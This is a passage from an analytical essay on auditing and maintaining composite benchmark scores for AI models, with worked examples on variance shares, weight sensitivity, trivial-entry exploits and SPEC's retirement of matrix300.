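The correlation in these formulas has to be that of the composite score, which can differ greatly from the share of questions on which two variants agree. When a score is the equal-weight average of G tests, its sampling variance is

(1/G²) · Σ (σ_b² / n_b)

where σ_b² is the variance per question on test b and n_b is its number of questions. A test with a tenth as many questions contributes ten times as much variance.

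Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and scored them on GSM8K, which has 1,319 mathematics questions, and MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. The variants' results had a correlation of 0.94 on MMLU and 0.40 on GSM8K. Pooling all the questions gives a correlation of 0.90, which suggests that selecting the best-scoring variant could gain little. But the correlation for the average of the two benchmark scores is 0.46, because GSM8K contributes 91% of the chance variance in that average despite having under 9% of the questions.

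This assumes that chance enters through the choice of individual questions. If it enters through the choice of subjects instead, MMLU contributes much more variance, because it has only 57 subjects, and the composite's correlation rises to 0.92. An auditor has to decide whether a new edition of the test would change its questions or its subjects.

Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* averages three tests with 132, 66 and 124 tasks. If the variance per task is the same across tests, the smallest test contributes 49% of the average's sampling variance, although it has only a third of the weight.

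Each test adds to the variance of the composite score by its squared weight times its variance per task, divided by its number of tasks. The Intelligence Index without AA-Briefcase has a standard error of about 1.5 points if the variance per task is 0.25, the maximum for a pass-or-fail test. The 110 science tasks contribute 61% of the composite's variance, while the 4,000 questions in HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience contribute less than 2%. If two models' results on individual tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap between their scores is also 1.5 points. Opus's 1-point lead over Astra is smaller than that, but its 12-point lead over Kimi is much larger.

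Private questions stop developers from training on the answers. They don't stop selection if a developer can have several variants scored before release.

### An average can hide unreliability

Two models that average 97% on a single try can behave very differently. One might always fail the same 3% of questions, so it would still get 97% of them right on all five of five tries. The other might have a 3% chance of failing any question on each try, so it would get all five tries right only 0.97⁵ ≈ 86% of the time. A user can learn to avoid the kinds of questions the first model fails, but has to check every answer from the second.

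Most of the Intelligence Index doesn't distinguish consistent models from inconsistent ones. It runs several tests three or five times per task and averages the results. A model that always solves the same 60% of tasks gets the same score as one that solves every task 60% of the time, although the second would solve only 22% of them in all of three runs. Artificial Analysis already has the data to publish both the average and the share of tasks solved in every run. It uses the stricter rule, five successes out of five, for AA-AnalystAgent, a test outside the index.

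### What survives reweighting

The best defence of these indices is that their components are strongly correlated, so the choice of weights matters less than critics suppose. For six uncorrelated tests with equal spreads, an equally weighted composite has a correlation of 0.75 with one that puts 50% on one test and 10% on each of the others. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7, the correlation between the two composites rises to 0.97.

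The Open LLM Leaderboard's ranking stayed mostly stable when *BenchScope* removed MMLU-Pro. The new ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.946 with the old one, so fewer than 3% of pairs of models changed order, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. But the leader fell to fourth, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places.

Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular industries, weighting the components by how often each capability appears in that field's work. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led all six, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. The best open-weights model was GLM-5.2 in five of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro in the sixth. The indices share many tests, so their agreement supports the weights more than the tests. Claude Fable 5's lead in the three main rankings on Arena, where users compare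 answers without knowing which model wrote them, is more convincing.

*BenchScope* sorted the leaderboard by total score and calculated ED for 500 models at a time. ED fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. Rankings differ more from test to test among the leading models than among those just below them, so weights matter more in the comparison that gets the most attention.

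Strong correlations are enough to support a claim that one model is in a higher tier than another, such as Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36. They are also enough for drawing up a shortlist, if it includes the models that other reasonable weights would favour. They can't establish which of two models a point apart is better, or how far open-weights models are behind. For a particular job, the relevant component is a better guide than the total, and a test that requires the same answer every time is a better guide for users who need that consistency.

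## Auditing and maintaining a composite score

An audit establishes which claims a composite score can support. The order of its steps matters because an early failure can make later results meaningless. For example, effective weights are unreliable if the components used to calculate them don't reproduce the published totals.

| Step | Evidence needed | Result that should stop publication |
|---|---|---|
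| 1. Stated purpose | Who will use the score, for which decision, and what they care about | Behaviour that the purpose calls bad raises the score |
| 2. Recomputation | Raw components, missing results, exact formula | The totals can't be reproduced within rounding |
| 3. Scale | The source of every bound and reference value | A losing entrant can change the winner |
| 4. Effective weights | Variance shares, and a breakdown of the winner's lead | A component that nobody meant to be decisive settles the result |
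| 5. Aggregation rule | Examples of what the rule lets systems trade | A strength makes up for a failure that users would reject |
| 6. Ranking stability | Leave-one-out tests, crossing weights, margins of error | The winner changes under weights that users would accept |
| 7. Trivial entries | Scores of entries that make no attempt at the task | One of them beats a serious system |
| 8. Top scorers outside the score | A relevant measure that the formula omits | It gets worse as the score rises |

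A composite score that fails step 6 can still be used to publish broad tiers, but not to name a winner. Failing step 1 or 7 is more serious, because the total then rewards the wrong thing.

### An audit from start to finish

*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (Liu and Ren, 2026) tests whether language models change their manner when asked for their own opinion instead of expert opinion. The benchmark placed first in the metacognition track of a competition on measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence. It is a good benchmark to audit because Liu and Ren published its component scores and an unusually frank list of its faults.

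They put 104 questions to eight models, each in five differently worded prompts. The score has four components:

- Wording is how much more often a model attributes views to itself ("I think") rather than to others ("experts argue") when the prompt asks for its own opinion.
- Stance is the matching rise in the share of sentences that express the model's own view, according to two judge models.
- Movement is the difference in content between the answers to a neutral prompt and to the expert-opinion prompt, divided by a ceiling and capped at 1.
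- Consistency is how well the model's position, for or against, agrees across three prompts. Chance agreement gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1.

The formula is

score = (0.2 · wording + 0.5 · stance + 0.3 · movement) · (1 + 0.25 · consistency)

| Model | Wording | Stance | Movement | Consistency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.975 | 0.523 | 1.000 | 0.257 | 0.805 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.982 | 0.539 | 0.855 | 0.329 | 0.782 |
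| Gemma-3-27B | 1.000 | 0.552 | 0.855 | 0.266 | 0.781 |
| GLM-5 | 0.910 | 0.393 | 0.875 | 0.304 | 0.690 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.571 | 0.382 | 0.819 | 0.493 | 0.619 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.636 | 0.365 | 0.863 | 0.301 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.438 | 0.225 | 0.905 | 0.258 | 0.502 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.471 | 0.091 | 0.795 | 0.223 | 0.399 |

The formula conflicts with its purpose. Liu and Ren want models to offer opinions where opinions are appropriate. But 24 of the 104 questions are factual, such as why enzymes speed up chemical reactions, and a good model should hardly shift on them. The formula averages these questions with the others. A model that shifts fully on the other 80 questions and not at all on the factual ones gets 80/104 = 0.77 for stance. A model that also shifts fully on the factual questions, for example by volunteering personal opinions about enzymes, gets 1, which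 adds 0.115 to its overall score before the consistency bonus. The score therefore rewards the behaviour that the factual questions are meant to detect. An auditor could stop at this step, but the remaining steps show which parts of the score can be kept.

Recomputing the eight totals gives values within 0.001 of the published ones. For DeepSeek, (0.195 + 0.2615 + 0.300) × 1.064 = 0.805. The text contains one error. Liu and Ren say that the 95% intervals of the sixth and seventh models don't overlap, but the published intervals, 0.530 to 0.684 and 0.418 to 0.589, do overlap.

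The scale for movement depends on which models are included, because its ceiling is the 95th percentile of their raw values, currently 0.199. Adding a ninth model with a raw value of 1 would raise the ceiling to 0.68 and move Gemma above DeepSeek. Liu and Ren recommend using a fixed ceiling in the next version. They found that using the highest raw value instead of the 95th percentile left the ranking unchanged, but that raised the ceiling by only about 5%.

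The movement component puts DeepSeek in first place, although it accounts for only 7% of the variance in scores before the consistency bonus. Wording accounts for 34% and stance for 59%. The nominal weights are 20% for wording, 50% for stance and 30% for movement. DeepSeek leads Gemma by 0.024 before the bonus. Movement adds 0.0435 to that lead, while wording subtracts 0.005 and stance subtracts 0.0145. Liu and Ren themselves list movement as a design flaw, because it compares a different pair of prompts from the other two components.

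The aggregation rule is mostly sensible because consistency can only amplify a shift, so a model that never shifts gains nothing from being consistent. But the sum inside the brackets lets a high movement score make up for a low stance score. For example, Gemini-3.1-Pro gets 63% of its total from movement, although asking it for opinions barely increases how many it expresses.

Leaving out wording doesn't change the ranking, and leaving out stance, which has the largest weight, swaps only fifth and sixth place. Leaving out movement drops DeepSeek from first to third. If wording and stance keep their ratio of 2 to 5, DeepSeek and Gemma tie when movement has a weight of about 0.17. Liu and Ren tried several other sets of weights, and DeepSeek won with every set that combined the three components because each gave movement at least 0.20. They don't claim a winner, since the intervals of the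 top three overlap. The gap below the top three is much more robust, since GLM-5 would pass Gemma only if movement had a weight above about 0.83.

The trivial entry for this benchmark is a program that ignores what the question asks. It answers the expert-opinion prompt with a fixed paragraph of reported expert views. For the other prompts it has two fixed paragraphs of opinion, and it uses the one arguing for the claim if the question has an even number of letters and the one arguing against it otherwise. The program can easily recognise the prompts because they are public. If the judges label the sentences as intended, it gets 1 on every component and a score of 1.25, the highest possible, because the formula does not check whether an answer is about the question. This program could also be the unusual ninth entrant that puts Gemma ahead of DeepSeek.

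A less absurd exploit is to add "I think" to opinion answers. If Gemini-3.1-Pro did this every time, and never attributed a view to itself when asked about experts, its wording component would reach 1. Its overall score would rise from 0.399 to 0.511, above Qwen's, without any change in the substance of its answers. Liu and Ren gave this component the smallest weight because they knew it was easy to game.

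The last step can't be completed yet. The obvious outside measure is how often the top scorers give opinions on the factual questions, but the released data don't include the judged answers needed to calculate it. Liu and Ren also haven't compared the scores with human judgments.

The components are worth publishing, but the total is not. The components support the claim that DeepSeek, Sonnet and Gemma change their manner more than the other five models, which describes their behaviour, not their quality. The next version should penalise models for shifts on factual questions and reject off-topic answers. It should also fix the ceiling and calculate movement from the right prompts, as Liu and Ren already recommend.

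### What the OECD and the JRC ask for

The OECD handbook, written jointly with the JRC, has ten steps: a theoretical framework, choice of data, imputation, study of the data's structure, normalisation, weighting and aggregation, uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, a return to the underlying data, links to other measures, and presentation. Developers should document their choices at each step. The uncertainty analysis varies not only the weights but also the choice of components, the size of the data errors, and the methods for filling gaps, scaling the components and combining them. This gives bounds on each country's rank.

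To show how a composite score relates to other measures, the handbook compares a technology index with GDP per capita and finds that one accounts for 47% of the variance in the other. It recommends removing any component that also appears in the outside measure, because the overlap would make the comparison partly circular.

The JRC also audits indices when their developers ask, including the Global Innovation Index and the Corruption Perceptions Index. *COIN Tool* (Saisana, Becker and colleagues, 2017) gives the version of the ten steps used in these audits, which adds a check of internal coherence before the sensitivity analysis. The auditor checks whether a few indicators dominate the result, and whether any add only noise or point in the opposite direction from the total.

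They also argue that robustness is a property of the conclusion drawn from an index, not of the index itself. An index of one thing will usually be more stable than an index of several, so a developer could stabilise a ranking by deleting the components that disagree with the rest. The audit above illustrates how robustness depends on the conclusion, since the same eight scores strongly support a top group of three but give almost no support for a single winner.

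Machine learning benchmarks have adopted the sensitivity tests more than the other checks. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on investment banking work, recalculates its ranking with three other importance scales for its criteria, then triples the weight of each category in turn. The ranking stays fairly stable. Cao and colleagues leave out FinTrace's nine metrics one at a time. Patel and colleagues found that the scale of t-match changed the ranks in AssetOpsBench more than the weights did. They advise future competitions to put all components on a common scale or to publish a robustness check beside the official ranking.

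*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) proposes a benchmark that tests whether robots stay within their permissions, recover safely from failures, survive software upgrades and remain accountable. Its total score uses 22 weights, none of them based on data. The paper recommends reporting the separate scores, ranking the systems under at least three weight profiles (equal, capability-heavy and accountability-heavy), and flagging any reversal in rank.

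Three weight profiles are better than one, but these three could miss a reversal in the ranking. Suppose robot A scores 0.90, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90 on permissions, recovery, upgrades and accountability, and robot B scores 0.75, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.70. A leads under equal weights, and also when either permissions or accountability gets a weight of 0.4 and the others get 0.2 each. If recovery gets the 0.4, B leads by 0.79 to 0.74. Using equal weights plus four profiles that each give a different score the 0.4 weight would reveal this reversal with almost no extra work.

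Neither the OECD's checklist nor the JRC's includes a test with trivial entries, probably because the indices they cover rank real countries. Machine learning is ahead on this. *PhysicsBench* includes correlation metrics that a model cannot satisfy by always giving the same prediction. Qin and colleagues say that refusing everything should not earn a high score. They need that principle because a robot that never moves gets full marks for respecting its permissions.

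### Defences against gaming

| Defence | Cost in transparency | Cost in comparability |
|---|---|---|
| Measures kept out of the score | None if published, some if secret | None |
| Hidden weights | Outsiders can't check the total | None while the weights stay fixed |
| Changing weights | Little if each set is published | Totals from different rounds don't match |
| Refreshed tests | Some while the new tests are secret | Old systems need retesting |
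| Components without a total | None | No overall ranking to compare |

Measures kept out of the score are the most useful of these because they can reveal damage that the score misses, as they did for driving, medical and legal systems. They become less useful if developers start using them to decide what to release, so an organiser should keep a few in reserve and replace them occasionally.

Hiding the weights does little to prevent gaming. Each entry with known component scores and a known total gives one linear equation, so anyone with three sufficiently different entries can work out three weights. Drawing new weights at random each round prevents this, but an entry's expected score is still its score under the average weights. A developer who wants the highest expected score will therefore act as if those averages were fixed weights. Neither method protects a quality that the formula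 omits, since its weight is zero in every round.

Changing the weights also makes progress hard to see. If the weights for melanoma program A changed from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, its score would fall from 0.72 to 0.685 even though the program had not changed. The OECD handbook accepts changing weights to set priorities, but says that constant weights may be justified for tracking change over time.

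Refreshing a test helps against memorised answers and narrow tuning, but it doesn't fix a bad formula. The program that always answers "no melanoma" would score as well on new photographs as on old ones.

Publishing component scores without a total leaves developers no total to optimize for, but users who have to choose one model will combine the scores themselves, often without noticing. For most public benchmarks, the best approach is probably to combine a fixed, published formula, component scores reported alongside the total, tests that change on a schedule, and one or two outside measures.

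### How SPEC retired matrix300

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit organisation whose members include competing chip makers, has been replacing parts of its processor benchmark for more than thirty years. The first version, from 1989, ran ten programs, compared each program's running time with its time on an old reference computer, and took the geometric mean of the ten ratios.

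One of the programs, matrix300, did nothing but multiply matrices and spent 99% of its time on a single line of code. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks* reports that on one IBM computer, an improved compiler (the software that translates programs into machine instructions) made matrix300 more than nine times as fast but had essentially no effect on eight of the other nine programs. A ninefold gain on one program in ten multiplies the geometric mean by 9^(1/10), or about 1.25, so that one program raised the computer's rating by about a quarter.

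*Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, a 1992 magazine article by Case, calls the optimisation legitimate and often useful. But matrix300 carried too much weight, so the total overstated how much the technique helped ordinary software. Some machines also finished the program in under six seconds. SPEC dropped matrix300 from the 1992 version and raised the number of floating-point programs, which calculate with decimals, from six to fourteen. A ninefold gain on one program would raise a mean of six by 44%, but a mean of fourteen by only 17%. Floating-point ratings fell by 17% on one Sun workstation and by 40% on one from IBM.

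A second program, eqntott, was dropped in 1995. It spent about four fifths of its time in one small subroutine, which compiler writers learned to speed up. Weicker (1995), in *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence*, concludes that such programs are unsuitable as benchmarks, however useful they are otherwise, and that changing a benchmark's programs from time to time weakens the incentive for narrow tuning.

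SPEC also has rules about what counts as narrow. Under one test in its current rules, an optimisation is acceptable if it speeds up part of at least one independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%. Organisers of machine learning benchmarks could similarly ask for a gain on a task unrelated to the benchmark.

When SPEC found that an Intel compiler had used advance knowledge of one test program, it stopped publishing such results. It also added a note to more than 2,600 existing results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*. The note, which ServeTheHome reproduces, says that the results stay in the database for historical reference. This is better than deleting them because readers can still see what happened.

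### Changing a formula in use

Any change to the components, scales, weights or rule needs a new version number, which should be part of the score's name. In January 1992, SPEC added "89" to the names of its original metrics to distinguish them from the new ones. Even so, Case found vendors still quoting the 1989 figures, which were usually higher.

SPEC now also sets deadlines for switching to a new version. SPEC (2026) released its newest processor benchmark on May 5, 2026. Its transition rules require anyone who submits a result from the 2017 version more than three months after the release to submit one from the new version too. After six months, SPEC accepts no more 2017 results for its website. It offers no formula for converting old scores into new ones, because the tests differ too much.

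If only the formula changes, the organiser can rescore every old entry from stored component results and publish both the old and new totals for a while. If the tests change, the organiser has to run some old systems on both versions of the tests. CARLA's renumbering of its leaderboard is a good example to follow.

Scores should also be recalculated when tasks are found to be faulty. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) removed tasks that an automated auditor had flagged from five benchmarks and recalculated the published results. Removing only the tasks with major faults still changed the scores enough to matter for rankings. The paper recommends publishing the corrected scores beside the raw ones.

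Weights estimated from data also need version numbers. When Zhu and colleagues updated the Benchmark Health Index in June 2026, no weight changed by more than 1.8 percentage points, and the median benchmark present in both versions moved three places. The effect was small, but a reader comparing two scores can't tell how much of the difference comes from the weights.

A component is saturated when the differences between systems are no larger than its measurement error. Before retiring a saturated component, the organiser should check whether it still matters for weaker systems. In StoreBench, dropping continuity and rescaling the other weights would leave the ranking of the seven models unchanged and lower DeepSeek's score from 0.700 to 0.667, but continuity still matters for weaker agents. Retiring a component also reduces its weight to zero, which gives developers a reason to neglect it.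 If users still need the quality it measures, the organiser should turn the component into a gate or keep measuring it outside the score.

A component may dominate the score because systems really do differ most on what it measures, so dominance alone is not a reason to retire it. The organiser should check whether gains on the component carry over to independent tasks, since gains on matrix300 mostly did not. The organiser should also publish the criteria for retirement before any component meets them. Otherwise, whoever loses rank will suspect that the organiser deliberately timed the retirement.
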